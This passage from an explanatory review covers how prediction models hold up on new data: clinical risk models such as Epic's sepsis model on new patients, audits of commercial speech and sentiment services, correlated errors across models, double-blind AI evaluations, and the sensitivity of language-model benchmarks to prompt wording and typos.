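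Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed rates. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% should have the event. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. If it doubled every patient's predicted risk, the AUC would stay the same, but a patient with a true risk of 10% might receive a treatment meant for people at 20%.

Researchers often summarise calibration by a slope, calculated by regressing the new patients' outcomes on the model's predicted log-odds. A slope of 1 means that the predicted differences between patients are right on average, and a slope below 1 means that they are too large. For example, predicted risks of 5% and 50% imply a 19-fold difference in odds. If the slope is 0.64, the real difference is only about 6.6-fold (19 to the power of 0.64).

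### 104 cardiovascular models on new patients

Gulati and colleagues tested 104 models on patient records from 17 clinical-trial datasets, in 158 combinations. The models, published between 1990 and 2015, cover heart failure, acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and closely related emergencies) and healthy people at risk of heart disease. The researchers started with 674 candidates but could not test most of them, usually because the trials had not recorded the variables the models needed.

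The median AUC was 0.76 on the patients used to build the models and 0.64 on new patients. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and relative to that baseline the typical model lost 49% of its ability to discriminate. The loss was 30% when clinical experts judged the two groups of patients to be closely related and 55% when they did not.

Calibration was poor too, with a median slope of 0.64. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was typically about half the average risk, so in a trial where 10% of patients had the event, predictions would typically be off by about 5 percentage points. In 111 of the 132 combinations with a calibration result, the gap exceeded 30% of the average risk.

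Whether errors of this size do harm depends on how doctors use the predictions. Suppose a doctor treats everyone whose predicted risk is at least t. The net benefit of using the model on n patients is

(true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / n.

With t at 20%, each unnecessary treatment subtracts a quarter of what a correct one adds. If the model flags 100 of 1,000 patients and 18 of them go on to have the event, the net benefit is (18 − 82 × 0.25) / 1,000, or −0.0025. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero, so the doctor would do better without the model. Gulati and colleagues called a model harmful at a given threshold if treating everyone or treating nobody would have given a higher net benefit.

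They then tried three repairs. The first and simplest shifts all predictions up or down to match the new patients' overall event rate. The second also corrects the slope, and the third, which is the most thorough, re-estimates every coefficient. The table shows the share of the 132 combinations in which the model was harmful.

| Version of the model | Threshold at half the average risk | At the average risk | At twice the average risk | Anywhere in that range |
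|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 55% | 8% | 44% | 91% |
| Overall level corrected | 49% | 0% | 40% | 73% |
| Level and slope corrected | 19% | 0% | 20% | 53% |
| All coefficients re-estimated | 17% | 0% | 22% | 48% |

Correcting the level reduced the average calibration error by a median of 56%, and correcting the slope as well reduced it by 93%. Neither correction changes how the model ranks patients, so neither can recover any of the lost AUC.

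The 91% figure may be too pessimistic, as Gulati and colleagues accept, because it counts every model that does badly at any threshold in the range, including thresholds that no doctor would use. The corrections, however, may work less well in practice than they did in the study. The researchers fitted them to data from the same trial on which they scored the model, whereas a hospital would have to fit them to past patients and use them for future ones.

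### When the AUC falls although the model is right

A model can have a lower AUC at a new hospital even when its risk estimates are just as accurate. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with a 10% risk and 100 with a 50% risk, and a model gives each patient the correct probability. Its AUC is 0.74. At another hospital, 100 patients have a 30% risk and 100 have a 50% risk. The model is again exactly right about each patient's risk, but its AUC is only 0.60 because the risks are closer together, which makes the patients harder to rank.

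To correct for this difference in case mix, researchers calculate the AUC the model would have on the new patients if its predicted risks were correct. They simulate an outcome for each patient using the predicted risk as the probability, compute the AUC on the simulated outcomes, and repeat this at least a hundred times. A drop from the original AUC to this benchmark comes from the change in case mix (a covariate shift). If the observed AUC is lower still, the rest of the drop comes from errors in the model.

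Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, tested the method on simulated patients, using a model with a single predictor and an AUC of 0.92. When the new patients varied less but the predictor worked as before, the AUC fell to 0.88 and the benchmark fell by almost the same amount. In another simulation, the new patients varied more and the predictor's effect was a third weaker. The AUC stayed at 0.92 but the benchmark was 0.96, which showed that the wider mix of patients had hidden a robustness failure.

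Nieboer and colleagues built a model of death within six months of a brain injury, with an AUC of 0.71, and tested it on patients from 14 other studies. They compared each AUC with a benchmark, the AUC expected for that study's patients if the model's predicted risks were correct. In one study, the AUC was 0.68 and the benchmark 0.69, so the case mix accounts for nearly all of the loss. In another, the AUC was 0.69 but the benchmark was 0.77. Refitting the model to that study's patients raised the AUC only to 0.73, so the predictors were less informative there than the original coefficients implied.

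For the cardiovascular models, the median benchmark was 0.68, between the original 0.76 and the observed 0.64. Gulati and colleagues attribute about half the loss to case mix and half to errors in the models. The three medians suggest a larger share for case mix, but they don't all cover the same validations. For acute coronary syndrome, the AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.70 and the benchmark was 0.71, so these models ranked patients about as well as could be expected. Clinical trials admit a narrow range of patients, so the loss from case mix might be smaller in an ordinary hospital.

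But case mix can't explain the poor calibration. A correct model has a calibration slope of 1 no matter how varied the patients are, so a median slope of 0.64 is strong evidence of errors in the models. Some of these errors may come from the original studies, since a model fitted too closely to a small sample exaggerates the differences between patients, which lowers the slope.

### The Epic sepsis model

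Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which supplies electronic records to more than half of US hospitals, offers a model that calculates each inpatient's sepsis risk every 15 minutes. The original version is a logistic regression. Hundreds of hospitals were already using it when Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

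Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts for 6,971 hospital stays (18%). It caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases and missed 1,709 (67%). Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not already received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 patients flagged.

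Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports Epic's reply that the threshold was low, suited to a team that wants to flag more patients, and that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. Epic also argued that the 183 patients might otherwise have been missed. According to MedCity News (2021), the company pointed to a preprint from Colorado in which the model was more accurate than the hospital system's existing warning score.

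The objection about the threshold is weak because a higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed even more cases, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. The Colorado result is compatible with Michigan's because a model with a low AUC can still outperform a worse one.

A better defence of Epic is that it and the University of Michigan team measured different things. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by when a clinician intervened, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria and left out scores that came after a clinician had already acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the disagreement was over the definition. The move to a new hospital therefore can't explain all of the fall of 0.13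 to 0.20.

Later studies of the original version mostly agreed with Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with a total sample of 922,754 and found an AUC of 0.65, with large differences between sites. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse at those with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses.

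The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers gave it only data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment. The model's inputs included antibiotics, so it may have been detecting that doctors already suspected sepsis, which would give those doctors little early warning.

### Version 2 of the sepsis model

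In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that uses boosted trees. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version was better at every site.

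Every site had adjusted version 2 to its own past patients before using it, so the study doesn't show how well the unadjusted model works at new hospitals, or how much of the improvement came from the adjustment. The model also can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, and the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before having one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

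Even after the adjustment, the score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its threshold from elsewhere could get far too many alerts or miss most of its cases. At the 60% setting, staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

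Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, show how much such figures depend on how researchers define sepsis and which patients they include. They ran a locally trained copy of version 2 on 198,494 visits to hospitals in Massachusetts, without showing clinicians the scores. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 under three standard definitions of sepsis. Under the definition that gave 0.89 for all visits, the AUC was only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. About two thirds of all visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. Few of them had sepsis, and many were presumably easy to rank as low-risk.

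Case mix may also explain some of the differences between the four health systems in the other study. The highest AUC, 0.92, came from a hospital where half the visits lasted less than about five hours, and the two lowest came from specialist centres with sicker patients. Neither study reports the benchmark that would separate the effects of case mix from errors in the model.

### Classical and neural models on the same patients

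Comparing two models on the same new patients avoids much of this difficulty, because the case mix is the same for both. Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) did this in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, using intensive-care records from Dresden and Boston. They trained models of varying complexity to predict death, length of stay and readmission, then tested each model on records from the other hospital.

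Models of low and medium complexity, such as generalised additive models, transferred significantly better than the most complex ones. This is some evidence on a question TableShift left open, but it comes from only two hospitals.

Bohlen and colleagues also varied the amount of local data. A hospital with almost none could benefit from a model built elsewhere. With a small or moderate amount, it usually did better to train its own simple model, and complex models performed better only when local data was plentiful. Because the simpler models show how each input affects the prediction, the researchers could also identify measurements that the two hospitals recorded differently. A hospital can check for such differences before adopting an outside model.

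Other studies favour neural networks. *A transformer-based survival model for prediction of all-cause mortality* (Rao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, with a standard regression for heart failure. On 99,382 patients from 355 English medical practices not used in training, the transformer's C-statistic was 0.845 and the regression's was 0.728. The transformer had access to thousands of codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures, but a tree ensemble given the same codes reached only 0.754. The practices came from the same national database as the training data, so this was a mild test of robustness. The researchers tested only the transformer on patients from Boston, where it scored 0.802 after further training on local records.

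*Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* (2026) also used the Boston records as an outside test, and its results contrast most sharply with those of Bohlen and colleagues. With no lead time, neural networks had AUCs of 0.956 to 0.963, compared with 0.686 for XGBoost and 0.630 for logistic regression, and the gap was wider at outside hospitals than where the models were built. The study suggests that the networks transfer better because they can follow measurements over time. But a model with no lead time may mostly be recognising an injury that already shows in the blood tests. All the models did much worse when predicting 72 hours ahead, and at another outside site one network's AUC fell from 0.864 to 0.631.

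## Query-only audits of commercial language and speech services

Researchers could test Epic's sepsis model because hospitals held both its scores and their patients' outcomes. Customers of a commercial speech or language service usually have much less information for testing it. They send a recording or a text through an application programming interface (API), pay for each query and get back a transcript or a label. In a query-only audit, the auditor uses the same API but already knows the correct answer for each input.

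### How an audit works

Suppose a phone company wants to compare three speech services for callers who read out their account numbers. It collects recordings in which it knows every digit and which cover the accents and line noise of its real callers. It sends the same files to all three services within a few days. For each file it stores the complete reply, any confidence score, the settings, the date and the model version if the vendor gives one. It puts the replies into a common format, since one service may write "four" and another "4", and calculates each service's error rate. Some months later it sends the same files again. To look for robustness failures, it can also send a copy of each file with added traffic noise and compare the two replies.

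Query-only audits of commercial speech services are fairly cheap. *HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) lists 2020 prices of $25 to $60 per 10,000 spoken commands, so sending 30,000 recordings to each of IBM, Microsoft and Google cost $378 in total.

The main difficulty with query-only audits is that the vendor controls everything between the query and the reply, and can replace the model without changing the web address or telling customers. If an auditor tests one service in January and another in June, they can't tell whether the second is better or just more recently updated. Testing all the services in the same week avoids this, and choosing a fixed model version helps where the vendor offers one.

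A service may also cache replies, returning the stored reply when the same input arrives again. Repeated runs would then agree perfectly, and the auditor would underestimate how much the answers vary by chance. Adding a stray space to a text might get around the cache, but the space is itself a perturbation.

If a service uses hidden preprocessing, such as filtering out background noise or correcting spelling, an audit measures the robustness of the whole product. That is what a customer needs to know, but a researcher can't attribute the result to the model.

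Every query gives the vendor a test question, which may later end up in training data. The terms of use may also restrict automated queries or the publication of results, so an auditor has to read them before starting.

### CheckList and commercial sentiment services

A sentiment service labels a text as positive, negative or neutral. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested paid sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon with CheckList, a method they adapted from software testing. They ran the tests in November 2019 and got similar results in April 2020. CheckList has three kinds of test.

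A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences whose correct label is obvious. For example, a sentiment model should label "The food is not poor" as positive or neutral. Testers can produce thousands of such sentences by filling the gaps in a template with different verbs and nouns.

An invariance test changes a detail that should not affect the model's prediction. In a tweet asking an airline to be the first to fly to Cuba, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced "Cuba" with "Canada". The failure rate includes only cases where the label changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1.

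A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should move the score in only one direction, if at all. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive, so the service fails the test if the score rises by more than 0.1.

| Test | Kind | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly neutral sentences | minimum functionality | 0.0% | 7.6% | 4.8% |
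| Negated negative ("The food is not poor") | minimum functionality | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| Negation at the end ("…but it wasn't") | minimum functionality | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |
| Random web address or user name added | invariance | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% |
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | invariance | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Place name changed | invariance | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Negative phrase added | directional | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

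The failures on negation are the most severe, but they show a missing ability rather than a robustness failure in the strict sense, because a minimum functionality test has no original input to compare with. The invariance failures are milder but more relevant here. Adding a random web address to the end of a tweet changed about a quarter of Amazon's answers.

These percentages don't estimate how often the services fail on ordinary tweets, because Ribeiro and colleagues selected tests with high failure rates for publication, and sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" are much more common in the tests than in customers' tweets. Such tests are useful because they isolate faults that an average hides. For example, a version of BERT trained on film reviews correctly classified 91.5% of the real review sentences that contained a negation, but failed 84.8% of the time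 when the negation came at the end of a template sentence.

Microsoft's sentiment analysis team spent about five hours with CheckList and found many bugs it hadn't known about, even though its product had already been through many rounds of testing and repair.

### Five speech recognisers and two groups of speakers

An audit can also compare groups of people without altering any input. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, sent interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers to services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They matched the 19.8 hours of audio on the speakers' age and gender.

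Speech researchers usually score a transcript by its word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of words replaced by a wrong one, D the number left out, I the number added, and N the number of words actually spoken. If someone says "he is going home now" and the service writes "he going home no", it has left out one word and replaced another, so the rate is 2/5, or 40%.

Averaged over the five services, the word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and every service had a substantial gap. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so differences in vocabulary and grammar do not seem to explain it. Koenecke and colleagues therefore trace it to the part of each system that links sounds to words, presumably because the training recordings included too few Black speakers. The two groups also came from different cities,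 so regional accents or recording conditions may account for some of the gap.

### HAPI and services that change

HAPI ("History of APIs") tested the same services repeatedly over time, which the other two audits largely did not. Chen, Jin and colleagues covered six tasks, including spoken commands, sentiment and facial emotion, with three commercial services for each. They sent standard test collections to the simpler services in the spring of 2020, 2021 and 2022, and to the rest in autumn 2020 and early 2022. For every input they stored the predicted label, the confidence score and the correct answer, producing a public record of 1,761,417 replies.

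Performance changed in more than 60% of the 63 pairings of a service with a test collection. The table gives the accuracy of some of the language and speech services.

| Service | Test collection | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google speech | DIGIT, 2,000 recordings of spoken digits | 30.1% | 54.3% | 52.8% |
| IBM speech | DIGIT | 74.7% | 78.0% | 74.1% |
| Microsoft speech | DIGIT | 82.7% | 81.1% | 78.3% |
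| IBM speech | AMNIST, 30,000 recordings of spoken digits | 98.3% | 91.2% | 98.5% |
| Amazon sentiment | YELP, English reviews | 86.9% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Google sentiment | YELP | 95.7% | 95.7% | 95.7% |

The error rate of IBM's speech service on AMNIST rose from under 2% in 2020 to almost 9%, then returned to about its earlier level by 2022. Tests in only those two years would have missed the change. Yearly tests can't reliably catch such temporary declines in performance, and in 2022 Chen and colleagues began testing every six months. Between March and August of that year, the accuracy of an IBM service that finds names in text fell from 50% to 45% on one dataset.

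The change in accuracy also understates how many answers an update changes. From 2020 to 2021, IBM's accuracy on DIGIT rose by 3.3 points, a net gain of 66 recordings, but its answers changed on 412 recordings (20.6%). As many as 173 of those could have gone from right to wrong. A customer who had built a workaround for the old errors would have had to start again. Resending the files doesn't seem to cause such changes by itself, at least for sentiment, since Baidu's service gave the same labels in all three years.

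Confidence scores can change independently of accuracy. From 2020 to 2021, the average confidence of Microsoft's speech service on DIGIT rose by 31.7% while its accuracy fell by 1.6 points. Many companies automatically accept answers above a certain confidence and pass the rest to an employee, so after such an update more wrong answers would go through unchecked.

The recordings in DIGIT come from speakers with American, French and German accents, and all three services were more accurate for some accents than for others. Google's update made its service much more accurate overall but widened the gap between accents. Higher average accuracy is therefore not evidence that a gap like the one Koenecke and colleagues found has closed.

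All these error rates date from 2019 to 2022, so although they reliably describe the products sold then, they are a poor guide to the same companies' current ones.

### When every service fails on the same input

The phone company could deal with one service's errors by switching to another if the other service handles the same callers correctly. Suppose three services each err on 10% of inputs, independently of one another. All three then fail together on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of inputs. If they all err on the same inputs, they fail together on 10%, and switching corrects none of the errors.

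*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) used HAPI to measure how often all three services for a task got the same input wrong, and compared this rate with the one expected if their errors were independent. The table gives the results for speech and text. The expected rate is the product of the three services' error rates.

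| Test collection | Error rates of the three services | All fail, if independent | All fail, observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUENT, spoken commands | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% | over 100 |
| AMNIST, spoken digits | 1.5%, 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.001% | 0.2% | over 100 |
| DIGIT, spoken digits | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 4.9 |
| SHOP, Chinese shopping reviews | 7.8%, 9.5%, 12.2% | 0.09% | 3.9% | 43 |
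| WAIMAI, Chinese takeaway reviews | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |
| YELP, English reviews | 4.3%, 11.1%, 48.6% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 9 |
| IMDB, English film reviews | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3.0 |

On the four collections of facial expressions, joint failure was four to six times the expected rate. The pattern therefore holds for all eleven collections. In most of them, the other two services also failed on around half of the inputs that the best service got wrong.

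The ratios are hard to compare across datasets because the joint failure rate can't exceed the error rate of the best service, which limits how high each ratio can go. The maximum was about 9 on IMDB and nearly 500 on FLUENT. Baidu's service, the weakest on the English reviews, chose correctly between two labels only slightly more than half the time. A service that is close to guessing shares errors with the others mostly by chance, which lowers the ratio.

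Mislabelled inputs can also inflate the ratio, because accurate services all count as failing on them. On FLUENT, the services all fail on about 300 of 30,000 recordings, whereas independent errors would produce about one such failure. A few hundred mislabelled or cut-off recordings could explain this, but such faults would not explain the 12.9% on DIGIT nearly as easily.

Updates did little to reduce joint failures, the inputs that all three services got wrong. From 2020 to 2021, Amazon's sentiment service made 303 fewer errors on the takeaway reviews, but the number of joint failures didn't change. The service corrected its errors on 78 reviews that both other services got wrong and began to fail on 78 other such reviews. Across all updates that improved a service, inputs that both competitors had failed on made up 27% of the errors available to correct but only 10% of those corrected.

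### Hard inputs or a shared weakness

Commercial services may fail on the same inputs because they share a weakness, perhaps from training on similar data. Papernot and colleagues showed that one set of altered images could fool classifiers hosted by both Amazon and Google. Services can also fail together because some inputs, such as a mumbled digit or a sarcastic review, are hard for any system.

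Toups and colleagues describe a simple model of this. A quarter of the inputs might be hard, for instance, with three times the average error rate. For services that err on 10% of inputs overall, that means 30% of the hard inputs and 3.3% of the easy ones. Even if the errors are independent within each group, all three services fail on

0.25 × 0.3³ + 0.75 × 0.033³ ≈ 0.68%

of inputs, nearly seven times the 0.1% expected without any difference in difficulty. If the hard inputs had four times the average error rate, the ratio would be 16. To match the HAPI results, the model needs 20 to 30% of inputs to be between two and five times as hard as average. Toups and colleagues consider these values quite extreme. They don't seem impossible for speech, where one bad microphone can spoil many recordings.

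Human labels allow a more direct check of the difficulty explanation. Ten people had labelled each picture in one collection of facial expressions. Joint failure was more common on pictures they disagreed about, as that explanation predicts, but it also occurred on pictures that nearly all of them labelled the same way.

Toups and colleagues found a similar mixture in 656 photographs of skin lesions, which two well-known AI models and two dermatologists had classified as malignant or benign. On lesions that both dermatologists classified correctly, the models' rate of joint failure was almost exactly what it would be if their errors were independent. This suggests that the models failed together mainly on lesions that doctors also found difficult. But the models' joint failure rate was 8.2 points above the independent rate for the darkest skin tones and 1.5 points below it for the lightest.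 A shared shortage of training pictures of dark skin could explain this pattern. Difficulty for doctors can't easily explain it, because the dermatologists' joint errors did not vary significantly with skin tone.

Toups and colleagues object to any baseline that accounts for difficulty, since an input may be hard for models because they share a gap in their training. They also point out that the cause makes no difference to someone whom every service fails. Both points are fair, but the remedy depends on the cause. More varied training data might help with an unfamiliar accent but would do nothing for a recording that is mostly static. The audit can't determine the cause from outside. In Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), a summary of the study by the university's AI institute, Toups says that the team knows nothing about the models or training data behind the services.

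### Shared wrong answers in language models

Multiple-choice questions allow a sharper test, because two models that both find a question hard may still choose different wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used recorded answers from two public leaderboards, covering 71 models on 14,042 questions from one and 349 models on 12,032 questions from the other. For each pair of models, they calculated how often the two gave the same answer when both were wrong.

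On the first leaderboard, each question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The actual models agreed 60% of the time on average. On the second, where most questions have ten options, the models agreed 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random choice among the wrong options.

After allowing for accuracy and other factors, models from the same company agreed more often, by 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between them. Agreement that close suggests either an undisclosed connection or a mistake in the leaderboard's data.

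Comparing only wrong answers removes only some of the effect of difficulty. A question may have one especially tempting wrong option that careful people would also choose. Errors in the answer key, such as mislabelled recordings, would also make good models seem to fail together, which may partly explain why the more accurate models agree more.

Shared errors also affect scoring when auditors use another language model to judge free-text replies, as they often do. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers in place of the official key, this overstated the accuracy of weaker models and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. The weaker models gained because their wrong answers counted as correct when they matched the scoring model's own.

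Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, adjusts for difficulty explicitly. The analysis uses a model from educational testing, in which the probability of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the language model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting these values to all the answers gives an expected result for each model on each question. If two models fail on the same questions more often than expected, their errors have something in common beyond the difficulty of the questions.

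Across 27,842 questions, the median agreement between models was 0.498 on a measure that already allows for each model's accuracy, where zero means chance agreement. After the adjustment, the median correlation between two models' remaining errors was −0.018, which is practically zero. The two figures are on different scales, so the drop can't be read as a percentage. In a second test, with ten models and 1,500 new questions, a small positive link of 0.068 remained between models from different families. The groups of models that failed together hardly matched the companies that made them. This may be consistent with the results of Kim and colleagues, who also found that the company was a minor factor.

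The adjustment cannot detect a weakness common to all models, because it estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has learned the same false claim from the web, they will all fail a question about it, and the method will record the question as hard instead of counting the failure as a shared weakness. The result is still good evidence that most pairs of models share little beyond what nearly all models share. Identifying what they all share requires an outside measure of difficulty, such as the human labels that Toups and colleagues used.

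Zinner's analysis is also self-published and credits a bot as co-author, and the public files are not enough to recalculate every result from the raw answers. Only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had answered enough of the same questions to be compared. Until someone repeats the analysis, the near-zero figure deserves less weight than the agreement rates of Kim and colleagues.

### Keeping the test questions secret

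Repeating an audit with the same questions is risky because the vendor has already received them. If the questions get into the training data, the next audit may show an improvement that customers won't see on their own inputs. Many vendors promise not to store test prompts, but outsiders can't easily check whether they keep that promise.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a possible solution that Google DeepMind announced on 27 August 2026. In a double-blind evaluation, the vendor doesn't see the test questions and the evaluator doesn't see the model. Two organisations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in this way. AVERI, a research institute for AI evaluation, used prompts on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, taken from a reserve that the industry consortium MLCommons had never shown to any model. Singapore's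 AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure, which relies on a secure enclave, a protected computing environment whose processor encrypts everything in memory with a key the cloud company can't read.

1. One side rents the enclave and starts it.
2. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Both sides check that this is the software they agreed on.
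3. The vendor uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the prompts, each over an encrypted connection.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. It may hide parts of its own code if an automatic check confirms that they use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever the two sides have chosen.

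An earlier trial in 2024 used only public material, including the old model GPT-2, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the nonprofit that develops PySyft. The 2026 pilot was the first in which both the model and the prompts were confidential.

The protection was less complete than the announcement suggests. Isaac and colleagues state without qualification that Google cannot see the prompts. But Trask and colleagues report that rewriting Gemini to use only open-source components would have been too much work, so some of Google's code was neither open to inspection nor covered by the automatic check. AVERI knew this and accepted it. An enclave is also meant to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip maker conspire, but here the cloud company was Google, which owned the model. Google's own services also signed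 and verified the fingerprint. The evaluators therefore still had to trust Google, though less than they would have with ordinary queries.

Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the pilot shows that the procedure works but not how Gemini performed. The procedure is attractive for robustness testing mainly because an auditor could send the same original and altered prompts every year without revealing them to the vendor. However, the enclave holds a copy of the model, and the public service may add filters or preprocessing that the copy lacks. The computing overhead is under 5%, but the legal agreements and code reviews take a lot of staff time. The vendor also has to agree to take part, whereas a query-only audit usually needs only an account.

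## Rewording and typos in prompts to large language models

A large language model's test score can depend on details of the prompt that don't affect the right answer. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of prompts, such as the capitalization of labels like "Passage" and "Answer" and the colons and spaces around them. The largest difference in accuracy between equivalent layouts was 76 points, for Llama 2 13B. The median gap between the best and worst of ten layouts was much smaller, at 7.5 points across 53 tasks. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested about 5,000 rewordings of task instructions, mainly on 16 open models. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one model's average performance by 28% and raised that of a larger version of the same model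 by 46%.

*DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) varied five features of the prompt together: the phrasing of the instruction (13 versions), the order of the answer options (6), their labels (6), the separators between them (7) and the presence of worked examples (2), for a total of 6,552 versions of each question. It contains 250 million answers, all from small open models. One of them, OLMo, scored from 1% to 99% on a common-sense test, depending on the prompt.

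Guessing among the four options on that test would give 25%, so lack of knowledge alone can't explain a score of 1%, but a preference for one position might. A model that always chose the first option would score 100% on the ordering that always puts the right answer first, and zero on any ordering that never does. This robustness failure would be caused by the order of the options rather than the wording.

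### How Brittlebench alters its questions

Brittlebench, the test by Romanou and colleagues, extends this work to commercial models and also damages the questions themselves. Its questions come from eight existing benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, which covers school and university subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. The other two require free-form answers. HumanEval requires short computer programs, and GSM8K requires solutions to school mathematics problems. Most of the published results cover only the six multiple-choice tests.

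| Family of edits | Versions |
|---|---|
| Word-level | typos, deleted common words, spaces around punctuation, runs of extra spaces, merged words, split words |
| Padding | five quotation marks, spaces or new lines at the start and end |
| Additions | a persona for the model, an emotional phrase, an explanatory paraphrase |
| Paraphrasing | new words, new sentence structure, free rewording |

By default, each word has a 50% chance of receiving a typo, a much higher rate than most people's. The check on meaning in the first section showed that nearly all the questions were still answerable. The few failures came from damage to critical words, such as a split in "greater than" or the deletion of "of" from a statement about quantities.

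Romanou and colleagues tested two commercial models (Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5) and six open-weight models (three sizes of Qwen3 and three versions of Llama), which anyone can download. The experiments took more than 1,800 runs. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, a cheap setting that many testers use, so its results understate what the model could do.

### Accuracy drops by model and kind of edit

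The table gives average clean accuracy on the six multiple-choice tests, with no worked examples in the prompt. The other columns give the accuracy drop, in points, from the most harmful edit in each family.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Additions | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
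| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level damage to the prompt lowered every model's accuracy by 6.5 to 9.4 points, with little difference between the smallest and largest models. The effect of padding varied much more between models. Adding quotation marks to both ends of the prompt lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy by 16.5 points, while adding the same number of spaces had no effect.

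Small differences between models in this table mean little, because the drops vary so much between benchmarks. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for GPT-5's word-level drop ran from 4.1 to 17.2 points, and Claude's from 4.2 to 10.1. The two commercial models could well be equally sensitive to typos and spacing.

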